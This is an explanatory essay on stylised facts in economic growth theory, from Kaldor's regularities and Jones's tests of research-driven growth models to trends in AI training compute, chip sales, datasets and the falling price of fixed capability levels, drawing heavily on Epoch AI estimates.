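# Stylised facts of AI progress and the growth models built to match them

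## What a stylised fact is and how growth models use one

A stylised fact is a broad empirical regularity that economists state without its exceptions and expect a model to reproduce. The standard example is the steady growth of output per worker in industrial countries over the twentieth century. Some trends in artificial intelligence look similar on a chart. The computation used to train the largest models has grown by a roughly steady factor for years, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen similarly. Economists have begun to write growth models around these trends, with AI progress as the output and computing power, data and research as the inputs. Whether the trends are regular enough for such models depends partly on what a stylised fact is supposed to do, which economists have disagreed about for more than sixty years.

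### Kaldor's regularities

The term usually goes back to Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, and to a paper he gave at a conference in Corfu in 1958, according to the dictionary entry *Stylized Facts*. Kaldor had already written in 1957 that a satisfactory growth model must account for the "remarkable historical constancies" in recent data. In the printed version of the Corfu paper, *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth* (1961), he listed six regularities of industrial economies:

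1. Output and output per worker grow at a steady trend rate.
2. Capital per worker keeps rising.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady.
4. The ratio of capital to output has no long-term trend.
5. Profits and wages take steady shares of income, at least where the share of investment in output is steady.
6. Growth rates of output and productivity differ a good deal between countries.

Kaldor knew that the list was rough. He argued that statistics always come with snags and qualifications, so nobody can summarise them accurately, and a theorist should be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail". The theorist then looks for a hypothesis that would explain the tendencies as if they held, without claiming that they are historically accurate. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa, in *What are stylized facts?*, point out that Kaldor mentioned only two countries, the United States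 and the United Kingdom, and that no worldwide dataset on growth existed at the time. They make this lack of data part of their definition of a stylised fact, which is a claim about a real phenomenon that nobody has yet validly inferred from reliable data. The lack of support must be known and openly stated, so a hidden spreadsheet error does not qualify.

Kaldor thought his list refuted the marginal productivity theory of his day, which implied that the profit rate should fall as capital accumulates. Adam Smith, Ricardo and Marx had also expected a fall, so a steady profit rate contradicted them too. Half a century later, Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, treated the first five regularities as features of the neoclassical growth model, which descends from marginal productivity theory. Smith (2019) notes the irony in *The Great Ratios in economics*. In the neoclassical model,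 if technology raises the productivity of labour at a constant rate, the economy can settle on a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at its own constant rate. Output and capital then grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant.

### A fact that rejected a class of models

Around 1990, Paul Romer, followed by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, built models in which growth comes from research. In the simplest version, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of knowledge every year, so the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers. If a country's population grows exponentially and a constant share of people do research, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

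*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared this implication with the historical record. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan the number more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. Jones measured productivity growth as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured inputs (here capital and labour) do not explain. This growth rate showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it drifted down in France and Japan.

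Over the longer period from 1880 to 1987, the growth rate of US output per head also ended up about where it had started, even though the economy changed a great deal. An economist in 1929 who drew a straight line through the logarithm of output per head since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have made a forecast only about 5 per cent too high.

The statistical evidence for constant growth is weaker than that makes it sound. Jones estimated that average growth differed by about a tenth of a percentage point between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so growth could have doubled without the test detecting it. The conclusion survives because the models implied much more than a doubling. In those models, a fivefold increase in researchers should raise the growth rate fivefold, so an economy growing at 2 per cent a year in 1950 should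 have been growing at about 10 per cent by the late 1980s. A rough fact is enough to reject a model whose prediction is this far off, but an economist would need a much more precise one to choose between two models with similar predictions.

The models could still fit the data if some other force had exactly offset the effect of rising research on growth. That force would have had to strengthen exponentially for decades, and Jones dismissed the idea as ad hoc. He took more seriously the objection that ideas cross borders, so counting researchers in only one country is misleading. Pooling France, Germany, Japan and the United States does not help the models, because the number of researchers rose steeply in all four.

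Jones (1995) addressed this problem in a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The 1990 models assume that research productivity rises in exact proportion to the stock of past discoveries. Jones relaxed that assumption, which makes the long-run growth rate depend on the growth of research effort, not its size. The number of researchers can therefore rise while the growth rate stays constant. Many growth economists disliked the model's implication that a permanent subsidy to research raises the level of income but doesn't change long-run growth.

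Others tried to keep the policy effect with a family of models in which a larger population creates proportionally more product lines, so the research effort on each line and the growth rate stay the same. These models reproduce the fact just as well. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compared the two families and concluded that nobody could say which described the economy better without estimates of the parameters. The fact had ruled out one class of models but left at least two, with opposite implications for whether research policy can change long-run growth.

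Economists have used Kaldor's own list to challenge a model of automation in the same way. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model implies that both the growth rate and capital's share of income rise as machines take over more tasks. But automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, and Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that both quantities were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one possible explanation, which is that people invent new tasks for labour as quickly as they automate old ones.

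### Compute, data and algorithms

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with Jones's repaired model and replaces the technology of a whole economy with AI. In the fuller versions of its model, three inputs determine what an AI system can do.

Training compute, the total computation used to train one model, is the easiest of these to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms include the design of the network, the training procedure, and the many small tricks that make training more efficient or more stable.

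Researchers can't count algorithms directly, so they measure the effect of algorithms instead. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic progress is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, usually given as a factor per year. Better data also reduces the compute needed, so measured algorithmic progress includes the contribution of data unless a study separates the two. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

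Research effort in AI is the counterpart of Jones's scientists and engineers. It combines researchers, experimental compute (computation that a developer uses for research runs instead of for training a released model) and, increasingly, the labour of AI systems.

Economists measure how strongly an input affects output by its elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in that input while the other inputs stay fixed. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, for example, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) write the output of AI research as the product of computing capital and researchers, each raised to a power equal to its elasticity. They use 0.2 for computing capital and 0.8 for researchers, based on the share of payroll in the output of American research organisations, and did not tune these values to fit the AI data. One per cent more computing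 capital then yields 0.2 per cent more output, and twice as much yields only about 15 per cent more (2 to the power 0.2 is 1.149). If computing capital doubles every two years while nothing else changes, output doubles every ten years, about the pace at which Douglas and Verstyuk find AI papers and patents growing.

Douglas and Verstyuk's equation also has a multiplying term for everything else, which is again a residual. It may include better ideas, but it also includes the effects of any inputs that the equation omits or mismeasures. For example, they lack better data, so they assume that AI research uses a constant fraction of all computing capital. They say this fraction has probably risen in recent years, and the residual would include the effect of any such rise.

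### Converting growth rates

Writers on AI give the same trend as a factor per year, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If a quantity grows by a factor *f* each year, then:

- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *f*
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *f*

A quantity that grows 5x a year doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months, where 0.301 and 0.699 are the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 5. It gains 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so it rises tenfold about every 17 months. Conversely, a doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. The figures in the table are arithmetic conversions.

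| Factor per year | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year | Total growth over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 12.0 | 0.30 | 32x |
| 3x | 7.6 | 0.48 | 243x |
| 4x | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| 5x | 5.2 | 0.70 | 3,125x |
| 10x | 3.6 | 1.00 | 100,000x |

Growth rates of 4x and 5x per year have doubling times less than a month apart, but after five years the results differ by a factor of three.

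Growth rates are easy to combine incorrectly. Growth factors multiply and orders of magnitude add, but doubling times can't be combined either way. If training compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x (a made-up figure), effective compute would grow 15x a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and would double every 3.1 months. Percentages are also easy to get wrong. Growing 5x a year means increasing by 400 per cent, and tripling algorithmic efficiency cuts the compute needed by two thirds.

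Taking a root converts a total change over several years into an average yearly rate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The seventh root of 700 gives an average fall of about 2.5x a year. A stylised fact is a claim that the rate is steady, which this average does not establish.

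### Five questions for a candidate fact

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is only a candidate for a stylised fact. The disputes over Kaldor's list, and over the ratios other economists proposed alongside it, suggest five questions to ask about any such candidate.

1. Does it hold over a long enough period? The inflation-adjusted exchange rate between the dollar and sterling returns to a stable level over two centuries, Smith shows, although in many shorter stretches no such pull is visible. The reverse also happens, when a few good decades of a long cycle look like a permanent trend. Douglas and Verstyuk concede that even several decades of annual data make a small sample, because each year's value depends so heavily on the last.

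2. Does it hold across datasets? US growth fluctuated around one average from 1900 to 1987, in Jones's data, while Japan's jumped after the Second World War and then declined for decades. Sterling, so stable against the dollar, has drifted down against a basket of currencies.

3. Does it hold under other reasonable measures? Labour's share of income depends a great deal on what the statistician does with the earnings of the self-employed and the salaries of chief executives. In AI the choice can matter even more. Douglas and Verstyuk find that papers double every ten years, but that their index of benchmark results (scores on standard tests) doubles every two and a half to three.

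4. Is it true by construction? Kaldor remarked, half in jest, that most economic theories combine an accounting identity with a stylised fact, and it is easy to take one for the other. The profit rate equals the profit share divided by the capital–output ratio, so if those two are steady the profit rate must be. His list therefore contains fewer independent facts than it has entries. The same trap is open in AI. Someone who defines algorithmic progress as whatever growth in capability compute does not explain will always find that compute and algorithms together explain all of it.

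5. Would some plausible model fail to produce it? "Output per worker grows" rules out almost nothing. "Research effort rose fivefold and growth did not rise" ruled out the leading models of its day. The answer can change with time: Kaldor's first five facts were a challenge to theory in 1961, and by 2010 Jones and Romer saw no interesting debate left about how to explain them.

A "no" to one of the first three questions is hard to interpret, because a test of whether a ratio is constant also tests the data and the statistical method. Smith stresses that a rejection does not show whether the hypothesis, the data or the method is at fault. In practice, people who like the theory tend to blame the data.

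### When a stylised fact hardens

The serious objection to using stylised facts is that a convenient simplification can become accepted knowledge without being checked. Kaldor's list is the best evidence for this objection. In the year it appeared in print, Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud fitted trends to a similar set of ratios in US data for 1900–1953, and found significant trends in all but the wage share and the participation rate. Their standard errors were probably wrong, and the period included two world wars, but theorists adopted Kaldor's list and built on it without having answered these findings. Robert Solow, whose own model came to be supported by the facts, commented in 1970 that "it is possible to question whether they are facts". Later tests have not settled the matter. Smith cites one study of the G7 countries that found almost no evidence of a stable ratio of investment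 or consumption to output, and another that found more stability in British and American data after allowing for breaks in the trend. He calls the evidence as a whole "decidedly mixed".

The usual reply is to state the period and the measure every time. Anyone with newer data can test whether "the wage share in the United States showed no significant linear trend between 1900 and 1953" still holds, whereas "labour's share is constant" is too vague to test. This also fits Arroyo Abad and Khalifa's view that stylised facts are provisional, and that later researchers should supply the missing data and reword the claim where necessary.

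A cautious modeller might not rely too heavily on stated dates and definitions, since they are the first details to be lost when a result passes from a paper into a textbook or a slide. They allow others to recheck the result but don't ensure that anyone will. For "compute grows 5x a year", the minimum is to state which models and years the figure covers, and whether it describes the largest training runs or typical ones.

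## Measuring the growth of compute, spending and data

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so most figures for training compute are estimates. The main collection of these estimates belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its index page, *AI scaling*, describes a database of over 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950. Epoch AI also estimates chip sales, chip prices and dataset sizes, so the best-known trends in AI's inputs largely come from one source.

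### Estimating a single training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

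GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10²³. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction is used in this calculation.

If a developer keeps these numbers secret, an estimator can count hardware instead:

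training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the true utilisation were 30 per cent, that estimate would be a third too high.

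Epoch AI has used the hardware formula to break down the growth in training compute since 2018, for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to 3.6x, while a line fitted directly to training compute gives 4.2x. The gap arises because some models lack one or more of the three figures, so the growth rates come from different sets of models. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have risen, by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models have an estimate of it and the 90 per cent interval includes zero growth.

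### Choosing the frontier

Fitting a trend to "the largest models" requires choosing which models count as the largest. An Epoch AI analysis with data up to May 2024 shows how much the slope depends on that choice.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
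| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| The same, with two AlphaGo systems included | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

A model counts as notable if it is heavily cited, set a record on a well-known benchmark, is historically important or is widely used. The 9.5x growth for notable language models mostly reflects catching up, because they began small and their growth slowed around 2020, when the largest of them reached the size of the largest AI models of any kind.

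Including just two models, the AlphaGo systems that learned to play Go, lowers the slope after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x. Most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from, and Epoch AI excludes them as atypical of modern machine learning. Excluding them was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because developers increasingly train language models on answers that the models themselves generate.

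A line through record holders depends even more on individual models. The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew about 1,700-fold in just over five years, which works out to 4.3x a year. This rate would be higher if the line started a few months before GPT-3, when the record for language models was lower.

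The current headline figure uses the five largest language models at each date since 2020. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, this rule selects 42 models. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in the slope between cut-offs of five, ten and fifteen models, so the starting date and the kind of model are more likely to affect the estimate.

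Before GPT-3, training compute grew 3.2x a year among notable models and 6.9x a year among the ten largest. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within this range, but the range spans almost a factor of ten, so this is a weak test of how well such a trend predicts later models.

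### The rates as of November 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, lists these rates. The doubling time for training cost is calculated from its growth rate.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5x | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Training cost | 3.5x | 6.6 months | not stated |
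| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | since 2024 |

The last of these rates follows a surge of roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The estimate of cost growth has also changed, from the equivalent of 2.8x a year in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) to 3.5x. Over five years, the higher rate multiplies costs by about 525 and the lower by about 180.

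### Checking compute against cost

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys, so the growth rates should multiply. Multiplying 3.5x growth in spending by 1.49x growth in compute per dollar gives about 5.2x, close to the 5x estimated directly. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better value from chips for the rest. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

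The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval around the 5x estimate runs from 4x to 6x. Dividing both ends by 3.5 shows that any improvement in chips between 14 and 71 per cent a year would have passed the check.

The periods don't match either. The 1.49x is an average for 2023 to 2025 only. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If training costs had grown 3.5x a year throughout, compute would have grown 3.7x a year before mid-2024 and 7x a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a historical rate of about 30 per cent a year, which would give compute growth of 4.6x a year.

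The check also assumes that chip prices track the cost of using chips. The price-performance series divides a chip's peak speed, as listed on its specification sheet, by its purchase price, and leaves out servers, networking and electricity. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, and Epoch AI notes that the hourly rent rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, even though performance per dollar of purchase price had been improving. The units are also a problem, because the series counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the length of the numbers used. When a developer trains with numbers half as long, the chip can perform about twice as many FLOP per second, but its bit-operations stay the same.

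So the three rates are compatible, and spending clearly contributed more than chips did, but the check can't establish any of the rates to within ten or twenty per cent.

### Stocks and flows of computing power

The chips that manufacturers sell each quarter are a flow into the stock of existing chips. Both are usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases this conversion on speed in 8-bit operations.

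An older figure seems to conflict with the 2.5x. According to Epoch AI, total available computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. This sounds like the growth of the stock, but it comes from a line fitted to quarterly sales. Both figures therefore describe the same flow over different periods. The 3.3x includes the surge of 2023 and the 2.5x starts after it. (The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI shows, which also happens to be 3.3x a year. It is a separate quantity.)

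Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that sales were 2.7 times those of 2024. These two numbers are enough to work out how the stock changes after sales growth slows. The calculation uses the stock at the end of 2024 as one unit.

- In 2025 the stock grew from 1 to 3, so sales were 2.
- Sales in 2024 were therefore 2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.74. The stock at the end of 2023 was 0.26, and it grew 3.9x during 2024.
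- If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, they come to 5. The stock reaches 8 and grows 2.7x.
- Another year at 2.5x takes the stock to 20.5, which is growth of 2.6x.

After a surge, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for some time, and then its growth rate moves towards that of sales. A headline in Epoch AI's index for November 2026 gives the past year's growth in compute capacity as 2.6x, which is close to the result of this arithmetic if the figure refers to the stock. Sales growth might be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant, and buyers may be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

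All of these figures include some chips that are not running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The sales data also don't subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI expects this to matter little while the stock grows this quickly.

A modeller needs to know the stock because it determines how much computation developers can do. Training compute has grown faster than the stock, 5x a year against about 3x in 2025. Longer training runs explain most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020, so the computing power in use at any moment of a run has grown about 3.6x a year (5 / 1.4), only a little faster than the world's stock. The rest of the difference comes from a few developers taking a larger share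 of that stock, which can't continue indefinitely.

### Final training runs and experiments

Training compute covers the run that produces a released model, but developers also do a great deal of computing beforehand, including experiments at various scales. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they prepared to list their shares. Most of the two developers' models are public, so their final runs can be estimated separately. At all three companies, final runs took less than half of the research compute.

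A company that copies methods from the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

This split matters because growth models usually take experimental compute as an input, while the long data series covers training compute. Substituting training compute for experimental compute assumes that the split stays constant. Suppose final runs take 20 per cent of research compute and training compute then grows fivefold in a year. If the share stays at 20 per cent, experimental compute also grows fivefold. If the share falls to 10 per cent, experimental compute grows 11-fold, and if it rises to 40 per cent, it grows only 1.9-fold. A snapshot of three companies does not show which of these has happened.

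Company totals are a rough substitute. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year. Spending on compute grows at a similar rate, 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. But these totals include inference compute, which serves customers, so they would overstate the growth of research compute if sales grew faster than research.

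### Data and research staff

Our World in Data (2026) measures dataset size by counting each distinct data point once, however many times the model sees it. A model trained on the same trillion tokens four times therefore has a dataset of one trillion tokens, although the formula for training compute uses four trillion. Units also differ between fields, with tokens for text, pictures for image models and clips for video, so a single growth rate for all of AI would mean little.

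Epoch AI finds that datasets for language models grow 3.7x a year, based on a database that starts in 2010. The largest now contain tens of trillions of words. At that rate, a dataset the size of GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have grown to more than 200 trillion after five years. Growth to 30 trillion tokens, one value in the observed range, would instead be 2.5x a year over the same period. The long-run rate therefore probably overstates how quickly the largest datasets have grown since 2020. The 5x and 3.7x rates also cover different models and periods, so their ratio of 1.35x a year is not a reliable estimate of growth in model parameters.

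The data on research staff are far worse. Jones could compare productivity with four decades of official counts of scientists and engineers, but AI has no comparable public series for the people who improve algorithms. Payroll is an imperfect substitute. Epoch AI could separate staff costs from other spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic. Payroll would also exaggerate growth in headcount, because companies such as Meta are offering top researchers enormous pay.

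The gap can easily dominate a model's results. Douglas and Verstyuk use elasticities of 0.2 for computing capital and 0.8 for researchers. With these values and compute growing 4x a year, research effort grows 1.5x a year if the number of researchers grows 20 per cent a year, and 2.3x a year if it doubles annually. Nobody outside the companies can say which rate is closer to the truth, so any growth rate a modeller chooses for research staff is an assumption.

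### The missing closed models

The 5x-a-year trend in compute is least reliable for the most recent period. Leading developers no longer disclose parameters, tokens or chips, and Epoch AI acknowledges having limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The dashboard gives total growth since 2020 of about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the models behind the trend seem to stop in 2025, although the page is dated November 2026. For the year since then, the 5x rate is closer to a forecast than a measurement.

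One reason to doubt the forecast is that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 was still more capable, which may be because OpenAI focused on improving a smaller model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although more compute in initial training still helps.

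One smaller model doesn't affect a trend in the five largest runs, because the rule excludes it. But a growth model usually needs the compute used to train the most capable models, and until 2024 it was reasonable to assume that these came from the largest runs. If that stops being true, the largest runs could keep growing 5x a year while the compute used for the most capable models grows at a different rate.

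### Why compute grows so smoothly

Compute grows with unusual regularity for something that developers choose. They know from experiments that larger runs give better models, so they plan each generation to be much larger than the last. Large data centres take about two years to build, so companies commit their budgets well in advance. Spending also grows steadily, and Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies rises by about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying this 1.7x growth by the 1.49x for chips gives 2.5x a year, the same as the growth in chip sales.

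Training compute has grown much more smoothly than its components. Performance per dollar barely moved for more than a year before it jumped, and chip sales surged in 2023. A developer facing a pause between chip generations can still buy more of the current chips or train for longer, and either would keep training compute rising.

Some of the smoothness comes from the method. Selecting the largest models removes the small ones that would scatter below the line. In Epoch AI's tests, the average squared error around the trend was about a sixth as large for the ten largest models as for all notable models. The logarithmic scale also makes errors look small, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only five months' growth on a trend of 5x per year. When a chip maker's sales are known only by year or half-year, Epoch AI spreads them evenly over the quarters, which removes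 any variation within the period.

If planning explains the trend, the trend should last as long as developers can pay for their plans and believe in them. Compute would also depend on the progress it is supposed to explain, because better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next training run.

### The five questions for each input

The table applies the first four questions for a candidate stylised fact to each trend.

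| Trend | Long enough? | Same in other data? | Same under other measures? | True by construction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, 5x | About six years; the slope changed around 2010 and, for the largest models, around 2018 | Little independent data | No: 3.3x to 9.5x, depending on the models and period | Partly: the selection rule removes small models |
| Training cost, 3.5x | Unclear | An earlier estimate was 2.8x | Roughly: company spending on compute grows 3x to 4x | Partly, if the cost and compute estimates share hardware data |
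| Chip performance per dollar, 1.49x | No: three years, with one jump | The historical rate is nearer 1.3x | No: rents rose in early 2026 | No |
| Computing power sold, 2.5x | No: it was about 6x in 2023 | Capital expenditure agrees | The stock grew 3x in 2025 | No, though interpolation smooths it |
| Language dataset size, 3.7x | Yes, since 2010 | Little independent data | Probably slower for the largest datasets since 2020 | No |
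| Research staff | No public series | – | – | – |

Growth in training compute is the best candidate for a stylised fact, provided that the statement is limited to the five largest language models with known compute, from 2020 to about 2025. The trends in chip performance per dollar and chip sales are too recent to count as stylised facts, regardless of their confidence intervals.

The fifth question was whether some plausible model would fail to produce the fact. A model that assumes growth of 5x a year will always produce it, so the trend alone can't test such a model. Combining trends can rule some models out. Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips, which rules out a model where the largest run always uses the same share of that stock for the same length of time. The cost figures rule out a model where budgets stay fixed and training compute grows only because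 chips get cheaper. In that model, compute would grow 1.49x a year, or about sevenfold in five years. The measured trend gives a 3,125-fold increase over the same period, and even the low end of its interval, 4x a year, gives more than 1,000-fold.

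## Measuring the fall in the price of a given capability

Developers spend more each year on training the largest models, but the price of using a model of any fixed ability has fallen. Companies publish their prices per token, so measuring this trend takes less guesswork than measuring training compute. The hard part is matching models of equal ability, because most of the fall in price comes from new models and not from price cuts on old ones.

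### Fixing a score and following the price

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. At each date, find the cheapest model that reaches the score.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that lowest price.

The slope of the line gives the yearly rate of decline.

The best-known example, from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, tracks the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scores 64.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The price of a model at this level fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a 286-fold fall in 23 months, or about 19x a year (own arithmetic, 286^(12/23)).

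Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) points out that this is an average between only two observations. The second is the price of Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, a small Google model released long after GPT-3.5. Guido Appenzeller of a16z, which invests in AI companies, used the same exam in 2024 and found that the price fell roughly 10x a year. At a low score it fell 1,000-fold over three years, and at a score of 83 it fell 62-fold from March 2023. He also warned that developers can train on the exam's questions, deliberately or not. A small model that has seen the questions reaches the score at a low price without having the ability, so the price of the score falls faster than the price of the capability.

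### Rates from 1.7x to 50x

In 2025 Epoch AI applied the procedure to several benchmarks and many scores, using token prices from April 2023 to March 2025. The median fall was 50x a year, or 200x using only data since January 2024. Individual results ranged from 9x to 900x depending on the score, so the median is a poor estimate for any particular capability.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its posted prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and then fitted one equation to all the scores on a benchmark:

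log(price of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. The main results cover only "Pareto" models, which no earlier model beats on both price and score. Among these, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell 5.3x a year (90 per cent interval 2.4x to 11.5x). On a set of competition maths problems, it fell 11.7x a year (5.3x to 25.9x). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, is 4.7x, but it comes from 13 data points and its interval includes a price rise. With all models included, the three rates are 3.8x, 7.0x and 1.6x.

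Epoch AI has since measured the cost per question as well. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, 2026) looks for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. It finds that the cost has fallen 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives 7x to 10x for the games and 16x to 19x for maths. It also describes the fall as lasting five years, but the systematic data start in 2023. The earlier part of the curve is extrapolated with the help of outside research, as Tom's Hardware points out in *The price of AI is crashing*.

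A price index like those of statistical offices gives a much slower fall. The simplest kind, a matched-model index, follows the price of each model already on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that this index fell only 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model, and tend to launch a better one at a similar price. A hedonic index captures this by relating price to quality:

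log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price changes over time with capability held constant. Zhu estimated capability from 4,605 benchmark scores and matched these estimates to 21,024 posted prices. The resulting price index fell by 40 per cent a year (a 1.7-fold decline), with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
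| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 50x (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, Pareto models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 12x |
| Roodman | A question, by the cheapest route to a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13x |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x |

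Over three years, a fall of 50x a year would cut a price 125,000-fold, while 1.7x a year would cut it less than fivefold.

Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including overpriced models that few people may use, while the other studies track the cheapest models. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, and found that the price per token fell only 1.6x a year, or 2.3x for models above the 75th percentile. The choice of period and capability level therefore probably matters more than the choice between average and cheapest prices.

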